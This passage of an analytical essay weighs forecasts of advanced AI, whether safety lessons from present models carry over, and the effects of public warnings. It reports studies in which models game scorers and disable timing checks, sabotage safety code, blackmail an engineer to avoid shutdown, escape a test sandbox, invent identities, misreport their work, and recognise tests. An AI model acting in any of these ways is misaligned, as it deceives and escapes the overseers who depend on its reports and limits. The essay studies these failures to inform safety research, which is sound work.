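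In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky repeats a comparison of Russell's. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in 30 years, people would start thinking about it today. Anyone who wanted to wait would have to produce a schedule saying what to do and when. AI is harder to plan for in one respect, because nobody knows when it will arrive.

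The best argument for waiting is that *r* may shrink. If ten years of ordinary progress gave researchers real systems to experiment on and cut the remaining work from 20 years to 5, a ten-year warning would be plenty. Something like this has happened. Researchers can now study deception in working models, which was impossible in 2016, and some of the theory from that time assumed a kind of machine that nobody has built. But training people and negotiating a treaty take years whatever the state of the technology. Somebody also has to prepare in the meantime to use the new systems when they appear. The experiments in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were worth running however far off the danger was, so much of this dispute doesn't affect the case for them.

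### Whether anyone would see it coming

In October 2016 President Obama told *Wired* that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show it approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out" (MIRI reprinted the remark). This amounts to a guess that *w* is 30 to 50 years, which would be long enough for almost any research programme. But his remark was conditional, and he also allowed that general AI might never arrive.

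Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known argument that no such warning will come. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. When students were alone, 75% responded, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky infers that people stay put because they are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He expected plenty of evidence of danger from AI, but no equivalent of an alarm that would let people act on it without embarrassment.

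Yudkowsky also argued that the warning signs would be hard to recognise. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised one. If leading experts couldn't foresee success two or three years ahead, Yudkowsky reasoned, people outside the leading project had no chance of doing so.

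Both examples come from a writer looking for surprises, and experts have also made the opposite mistake. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 computer scientists from about 1972, in which nearly a fifth expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because he claimed that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that they can't see how until very shortly before somebody does it, not that the technology always arrives early.

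At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom thought general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose a test of whether software can tell what a pronoun such as "it" refers to. The best programs scored 50–60% on it, and he was confident that none would reach 80% in that time. Within months a program had reached about 70%. None had reached 80% when Yudkowsky wrote, but the prediction looked much less likely to hold than it had.

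Some people tried to specify warning signs in advance, and the results so far are mixed. One sign was a robot housekeeper, which still doesn't exist. Researchers at the White House workshops also suggested watching for a single method that could do what had previously required several, and for "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it learned on one task to many others. Large language models are such a single method, and they have gone a long way towards transfer learning.

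Etzioni's 2020 list of "canaries" had the same aim. Besides self-driving cars and limited versions of the Turing test, it included AI doctors and software that formulates its own learning problems. Etzioni promised that once one of these milestones was reached, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. A blogger's *Response to Oren Etzioni*, which reprints the article, objects that a milestone can't both show that human-level AI is close and leave ample time before it arrives. The blogger compares the plan to withholding money from disease-control agencies until an outbreak has begun. Etzioni might reply that a canary gives earlier notice than an outbreak does, but his article doesn't estimate how much earlier, or how long the off-switches would take to design.

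Yudkowsky's forecast has held up in part. He predicted that near the end, skeptics would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and informed people still disagree about what that means. But he was too pessimistic about how embarrassed people would be to say that superintelligence may be close. Saying so no longer takes courage, and the heads of the leading companies have signed a statement about extinction. In Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for a magazine read by US officials, experts say superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year.

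### How the forecasts have fared

The first of Etzioni's periods, ten years, ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, as the fellows had unanimously predicted. The 54 who said "more than 25 years" can't be proved right until 2041, and they will be wrong if superintelligence arrives before then.

Some of the forecasts that Grace and colleagues collected have already failed. Their respondents expected AI to take 43 years, until about 2059, to routinely prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam competition, where the problems have known solutions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes the AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026. Whether VP and VNP differ is a central question about the limits of computation, and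 it had been open since the 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI that month. The 2016 definition requires the machine to think of the theorems as well, but the respondents were still wrong about mathematics by decades.

They made the opposite mistake about laundry. They expected a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and none could. Their median probability that an AI researcher's job would be automated was 0% within 10 years and 1% within 20. The 10-year figure was correct, but the 20-year figure looks far too low now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, even with people supervising.

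Later surveys gave earlier dates. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outdo people at every task was 2047, compared with about 2061 in the original survey. The same review warns that wording still changes the answers substantially and that experts have no track record at predicting general AI, because it hasn't arrived.

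The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts a panel made in April and May. The panel's definition of general AI excludes physical work and requires a system that can outperform nine out of ten professionals on nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

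One of the panel's forecasts for the end of the year was nearly reached within three weeks of the survey opening. The research group METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of work for a human expert, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

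This was part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts, including Todd, also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that one group's median forecasts were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Half of that group expected AI to reach human level by 2030. Accurately predicting next year's test scores is only weak evidence that a forecast for 2030 is right, partly because it is unclear how test results translate into automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who forecast the automation of programming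 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear how long a task AI would have to manage before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, or whether any finite length would be enough.

Well-informed people can look at the same progress and disagree by a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will probably match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. The advances in mathematics were a major reason Patel's estimate changed. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before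 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Even Erdil's date for full automation, now considered late, falls within 25 years of Etzioni's survey. Full automation isn't quite Bostrom's superintelligence, but only six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within those 25 years. The majority of fellows may still be right. But Etzioni's claim that 25 years lay beyond the foreseeable horizon has already failed as a guide to planning, because governments and companies are now planning for that period.

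### What an earlier date changes

These forecasts also give a rough estimate of *w*. One of Etzioni's canaries was an AI that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. By the end of 2022 the public was using chatbots that could do this. That was about 7 years' warning if Patel is right about 2030, about 17 on Erdil's date, and about 27 on the expert panel's. A 20-year research programme begun at the end of 2022 would finish in 2042, in time only for the panel's date. One begun in 2016 would finish in 2036, four years before Erdil's date but six years after Patel's. So the case for starting early was good on any of these forecasts, though on Patel's even 2016 was too late for a 20-year programme.

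None of this makes a catastrophe more likely once the machines exist. The date matters because it determines how much time people have to prepare. Whether a very capable system would pursue the wrong goal, and whether anyone could correct it, are separate questions. The researchers who misjudged AI progress in mathematics by decades also gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their mistake is a reason to trust that figure less, but it doesn't show whether the true risk is higher or lower.

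AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to safety. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, so a machine that searches for proofs gets a reliable signal when it has found one. But nobody has a comparable test of whether a system's goals are the ones its makers intended.

Researchers seem less willing to wait than they were. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Grace and colleagues asked a different question, so nobody can calculate how many people changed their minds. But in 2016 most researchers thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than the rest of their field, and it would be hard to hold that opinion while wanting the field to slow down because of the danger.

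## Whether lessons from present systems carry over to stronger ones

Supporters of concrete research assume that people can learn something about far more capable systems from the small failures of present ones. Nobody could test this assumption in 2016, but researchers can now test part of it, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than anything Amodei and colleagues could experiment on. These models are not superintelligent, however, and people can still switch them off, so studying them can't settle what would happen with a system that nobody could correct.

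A lesson can carry over because the same failure recurs in stronger systems, because the same remedy still works, or because the same measurement still detects the problem. Any of these can happen without the others. If only the failure recurs, early researchers studied the right problem, but a solution for stronger systems still has to be found. If the remedy works but the measurement doesn't, developers may have solved the problem without being able to tell.

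### Reward hacking from a boat race to software engineering

Six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described a new example of reward hacking. They had trained software by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The software found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

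DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving a system extra rewards along the way so that it learns faster. These rewards can change which strategy is best unless they follow a rule that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. In its simplest form, the designer gives each position on the course a value, and the boat earns the difference in value whenever it moves. Advancing three stages earns 3 points and going back loses 3, so a full circle earns nothing. The rule holds however capable the system is, but it covers only the extra rewards, so the designer still has to get the main one right.

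The main measure of a system's success is very hard to get right, according to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical paper from 2022. A measure is hackable if some change in behaviour improves the system's score on it but worsens performance on the true goal. If a system can mix its behaviours at random, any measure that scores some behaviours higher than others is hackable unless it ranks every possible mixture exactly as the goal does.

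Suppose a cleaning robot can do nothing, clean one room or clean the whole building. The true values of these options are 0, 1 and 10, and their measured scores are 0, 9 and 10, so both scales rank them in the same order. A robot that cleans the whole building on half its days and does nothing on the others averages 5 on both scales. If it switches to cleaning one room every day, its average score rises to 9 but its average true value falls to 1. The theorem makes no assumption about ability, so it applies to a superintelligence as well as to present systems. It proves that a loophole exists, but not that a system will find it.

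The models of 2025 found many loopholes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, which a scoring program would time and check against a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that fetched the answer the scorer had already calculated, and the code also disabled part of the timing. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general collection of software tasks. It cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring function there.

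METR added various warnings to one of the research tasks, such as telling o3 not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The warnings made little difference. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the instructions presented the task as helping scientists do research with real consequences. METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

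METR notes that the boat software, unlike o3, had no general knowledge of what a race is, so it could not have known that it was cheating. After o3 produced its plan for the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. Explaining what people want would have corrected the boat software's ignorance, but it will not stop a system that already knows from cheating.

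*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test with four scenarios, also found that o3 cheated the most, often after being told not to. But Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cheating therefore doesn't always increase with each generation, and how a company trains its models probably matters a great deal.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those tricks worked. Once the model began to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to scores. When given code from a safety research project to work on, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.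 Ordinary chat training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

The most effective remedy in that study was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that the model otherwise learns to see itself as the sort of system that does forbidden things. An experiment on boat-racing software could not have uncovered this, because that software did nothing except race boats. Studying a failure in a small system may therefore not reveal its worst consequence.

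Some other problems from 2016 have also recurred. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model in simulated offices with email, sales software and confusing permissions, and in 18.8% of tasks it caused an unintended outcome, such as buying something without authorisation or disclosing data. These are side effects in the 2016 sense. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model reached outside systems during OpenAI's hacking tests that summer. The developers thought they were letting it experiment inside a safe region, but they had drawn the boundary badly.

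The evidence that failures recur is strong. Amodei and colleagues correctly predicted that more complicated systems would find more exploits, and that engineers' ad hoc fixes would stop being enough as systems gained autonomy. This doesn't show that the failures will recur in a catastrophic form. METR thought the cheating it had seen was "relatively benign (if annoying)" because o3 cheated openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

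### Learning from human preferences

Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues developed the idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two clips of a system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices by scoring each moment of the clips, and the system trains on the predicted scores. If the two clips have total scores of a and b, the program expects the person to pick the first with probability

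P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = 3 and b = 1, P is about 0.88. If the person picks the second clip anyway, training lowers a and raises b.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip without anyone writing a formula for one. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the software did. This was rapid progress, since the 2016 paper had proposed starting with 10% of episodes.

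The same work also exposed the method's weaknesses. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, a program playing the tennis-like game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up endless rallies. OpenAI's announcement described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the person judging the clips thought it was grasping.

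Five years later OpenAI applied the method to language models, with Christiano and Schulman, another of the 2016 authors, on the team. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks that required a model to use only the text it was given, feedback training cut the rate of invented facts from 41% to 21%. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which came out that November, with much the same method.

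This is the clearest example of a remedy that carried over. A technique that researchers had tried on simulated robots made language models useful to the public, even though the two kinds of software have little in common. It worked for both because it depends on people's ability to judge results, not on how the system produces them. This also limits the technique, because people can misjudge results, as they did with the robot hand.

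The training also introduced a new fault, flattery, because the systems learn from people's preferences and people like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found flattery in all five chat assistants they studied. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the problem obvious. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recounts that the chatbot began to flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's own tests missed this, and the company learned of it from users' reports. It withdrew the update within days and explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is the same problem as in the bleach example, with approval as the measure instead of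 bleach. Goodfire sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, so it has an interest in concluding that outside testing isn't enough, but nobody disputes that the episode happened.

A persuasive wrong answer is harder to notice than flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. More time might have helped these judges, but scalable oversight is difficult because people's time is limited.

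One proposed answer is to have AI help with the judging. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this would work. It rates language models as chess players are rated, from their results in games where one side oversees the other. In the debate game, two models argue for different answers and a weaker model has to pick the correct one. The paper then calculates how likely oversight is to succeed when a weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which in turn checks one stronger still.

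"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" assumes a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system. In chess, the stronger player would win about ten games in eleven at that gap. The best chain of overseers succeeded 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, and the odds got worse as the final system got stronger. These percentages come from simplified games and are not forecasts. The finding that oversight gets harder as the final system gets stronger is more credible, and it is a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep working unaided. Human feedback has worked across an enormous range of ability, but always on tasks where somebody could still tell good work from bad.

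### Training that reaches new situations

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so good behaviour has to generalise. Anthropic found in 2025 that its own training had failed to achieve this. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations and almost none of which involved a model using tools to act on its own. The training was adequate for a chatbot but not for an agent, which is an example of distributional shift as the 2016 paper described it.

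Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples resembling three tests of misbehaviour, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and used transcripts where the model behaved properly. This cut the average rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the model also gave good ethical reasons for its decision, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of that data, it fell to about 1%.

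They had equally good results from a set of conversations that barely resembled the test and was one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like scenarios. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model only gives advice. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit. The results depended on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step the rate was 19%.

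Another experiment used documents about the constitution and made-up stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on portrayals of AI in its training data, many of which are science fiction about machines that turn on people. They found, in support of this, that Claude misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI some other name.

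These results are encouraging because the test differed from the training, as real use will. They also show that a test score can mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that was not trained on those scenarios. A developer who saw only the blackmail score would have thought the two models about equally safe.

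Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why the documents and stories work. They also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. They noticed that a model can answer differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

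In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a gloomier summary in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the May experiments by Kutasov and colleagues compare many kinds of training and find a few that generalise, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Together they suggest that some remedies work in situations they were not designed for, but that nobody can yet predict which ones will. Both accounts concern new situations for models of roughly the same strength, so they don't show whether a remedy would still work after a large increase in ability.

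### Good scores and a shelved model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document for that model, compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose or designed most of the tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates in the card are far higher than in ordinary use.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted, off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
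| Looked for a way round a warning or restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Did something in simulated coding work that a user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI also found that Sol misreported its own work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra did. OpenAI wrote the test of warnings after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned the answers. The company wrote the hacking test after the summer's sandbox breakout and says it did not build training exercises to match the test, though its training does penalise cheating in general.

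The AI publication Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the breakout, as saying that a fall from a high rate to almost nothing suggests "whack-a-mole", in which developers cover up particular problems but leave the underlying drives alone. The experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes this suspicion reasonable.

The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied some evidence for it. The institute wrote its own test, in which a model has to solve a hard hacking problem and seems to have been given internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra targeted outside software projects that were not part of the task, sometimes inventing identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The runs were simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, so the institute can't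 say how it would behave outside a simulation. Still, Astra had a perfect score on OpenAI's hacking test, yet misbehaved in 12% of runs on the institute's test of the same kind of incident.

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and went beyond what people had asked for without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra both at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done.

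By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up what it had expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model handles without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Somebody defined a failure precisely enough to measure it, measured it before release, and acted on the result, which is what supporters of concrete research hoped for in 2016. By contrast, the tests missed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, and OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after a model had already reached outside systems.

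The shelved model is also a reason not to assume that remedies last. Whatever made GPT-6 Astra better behaved than Sol did not fully carry over to a closely related model from the same company within weeks. OpenAI caught the decline because the model misbehaved where its testers could see it. The case therefore supports continued testing of systems at about the present level, but it provides little evidence about a system that can behave well throughout a test.

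### Systems that recognise a test

A test doesn't show how a system normally behaves if the system can detect the test and behaves differently outside it. The vase experiments of 2016 did not have this problem because the software had no information about experiments, whereas current models have a good deal. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra for OpenAI and found that it mentioned being under evaluation in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo, which had only three days to test the model, concluded that such low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

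One partial answer is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 real tasks from its own staff with the new model in place of the old one. A judge asked to pick the genuine record from each pair chose the replayed one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Another partial answer is to set aside the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this second method works only when the model writes down its suspicion, and a more capable model might not need to.

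Testing is still useful despite this objection, because bad results remain informative. If a model misbehaves when it suspects it is being watched, as GPT-6.1 Astra may have done, developers have a good reason to hold it back. Good results have lost some of their value, and they will lose more as models get better at recognising tests. For people who expect no second attempt, this is the most serious gap in the concrete research view, because a developer would rely on a good result before running a dangerous system for the first time.

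METR warns that if developers punish a model whenever they catch it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways they don't catch. The measured rate of cheating falls whether the model stops cheating or hides it better. METR suggests using each discovery to repair the scoring program instead of punishing the model. This is slower but leaves the measurement intact, and it is close to the careful engineering on the 2016 list of remedies.

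### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Some people who worry about catastrophe think concrete safety research has done harm, and their main example is learning from human preferences. Language models before 2022 were impressive but awkward to use. Training on human preferences turned them into a product that attracted hundreds of millions of users and a great deal of investment, and started a race between companies. If AI is dangerous and time to prepare is short, research that shortens that time could do more harm than good.

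Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), defending the decision to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. Christiano argued that human feedback was the simplest plausible way to align a system and that more ambitious kinds of oversight build on it, so somebody had to get it working before anyone could study what goes wrong. Christiano also argued that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, and that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate what the models could already do, making progress faster and more abrupt once they found out.

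The argument about what companies would have done is plausible, because they had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, but nobody can test it. The argument about abrupt progress depends on whether society uses the warning. ChatGPT drew public attention to AI years before the models became dangerous at hacking, but it also brought forward the spending that produced those models. Christiano warned against treating progress in human-feedback training as progress in alignment, and did not claim that all such research is good.

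In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2021 agenda on unsolved problems, examined a version of this confusion. They gave each of dozens of models a single score for general ability, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely results on each safety test correlated with that score. Several correlations were very strong. More capable models did better on popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, so a company could report progress in safety when it had only built a stronger model. Results on social bias were much less correlated with general ability, and more capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

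A correlation of this kind shows where safety research is least needed, since a property that improves by itself as models grow requires no special effort. It doesn't show that safety research makes AI more capable. Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating on properties that don't improve on their own. Reward hacking seems to be one, since o3 was among the most capable models of its day and cheated more than the others in both sets of tests.

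The objection that safety research speeds up AI is strongest against methods that make a product easier to sell. Feedback training did this, and the better-behaved agents of 2026 will too, because customers will give more work to an agent they can trust with a company's accounts. The objection is much weaker against research that only measures failures, such as the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept a more capable model from going on sale.

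## What public warnings do to attention and policy

Critics have said that public warnings and safety research do more harm than good. In 2016 they argued that talk of catastrophe distracted people from the harm AI was already doing, would frighten off investment and research, and achieved nothing useful. The White House's reason for staying calm was that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. Experiments, spending figures and new laws have since provided evidence about these claims.

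### Distraction from present harms

Crawford and Calo claimed in 2016, without evidence, that fears about the future drew attention away from existing systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

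Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. If doomsday stories distract from present harms, people who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how average ratings changed among people who read about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correction.

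| What participants rated | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |

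The doomsday stories made people take catastrophe more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of present harms barely moved or went up. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three or four apparent confirmations by chance. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

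This is good evidence against a large effect on readers but weaker evidence against a small one, partly because only the May experiment included Britons. Participants in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

Crawford and Calo's complaint, however, was mainly about researchers and policymakers. A reader can consider two dangers very serious, but a committee that spends a hearing on extinction can't use that time to discuss court software. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open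 question.

Institutions' actions in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, give a rough indication of how such warnings affect attention and policy. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November gives the critics more support, since three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extreme dangers. The organisers said existing national and international efforts were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. None of this shows what the same governments and foundations would have done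 if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Doomsday stories may also have been too unpopular to distract many people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers work for organisations involved in public campaigns and take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to find that warnings about it work poorly.

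### The effect on investment

When ITIF's president gave the Luddite Award, he predicted that doomsday talk would erode support for AI research and adoption. But Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* puts corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, more than 13 times the 2014 figure. In November 2026 the Bank of England reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and it was worried that investors were lending too much to AI.

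The warnings probably did not hold back much investment, though it might have been higher without them. The boom in data centres came after 2022, when more scientists and executives were giving warnings than ever before.

Some critics argue the opposite, that fear attracts money because it makes AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT made people keener to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about it. If so, alarm and investment rose together because they had the same cause. The timing fits, since the pause letter and the extinction statement came a few months after ChatGPT.

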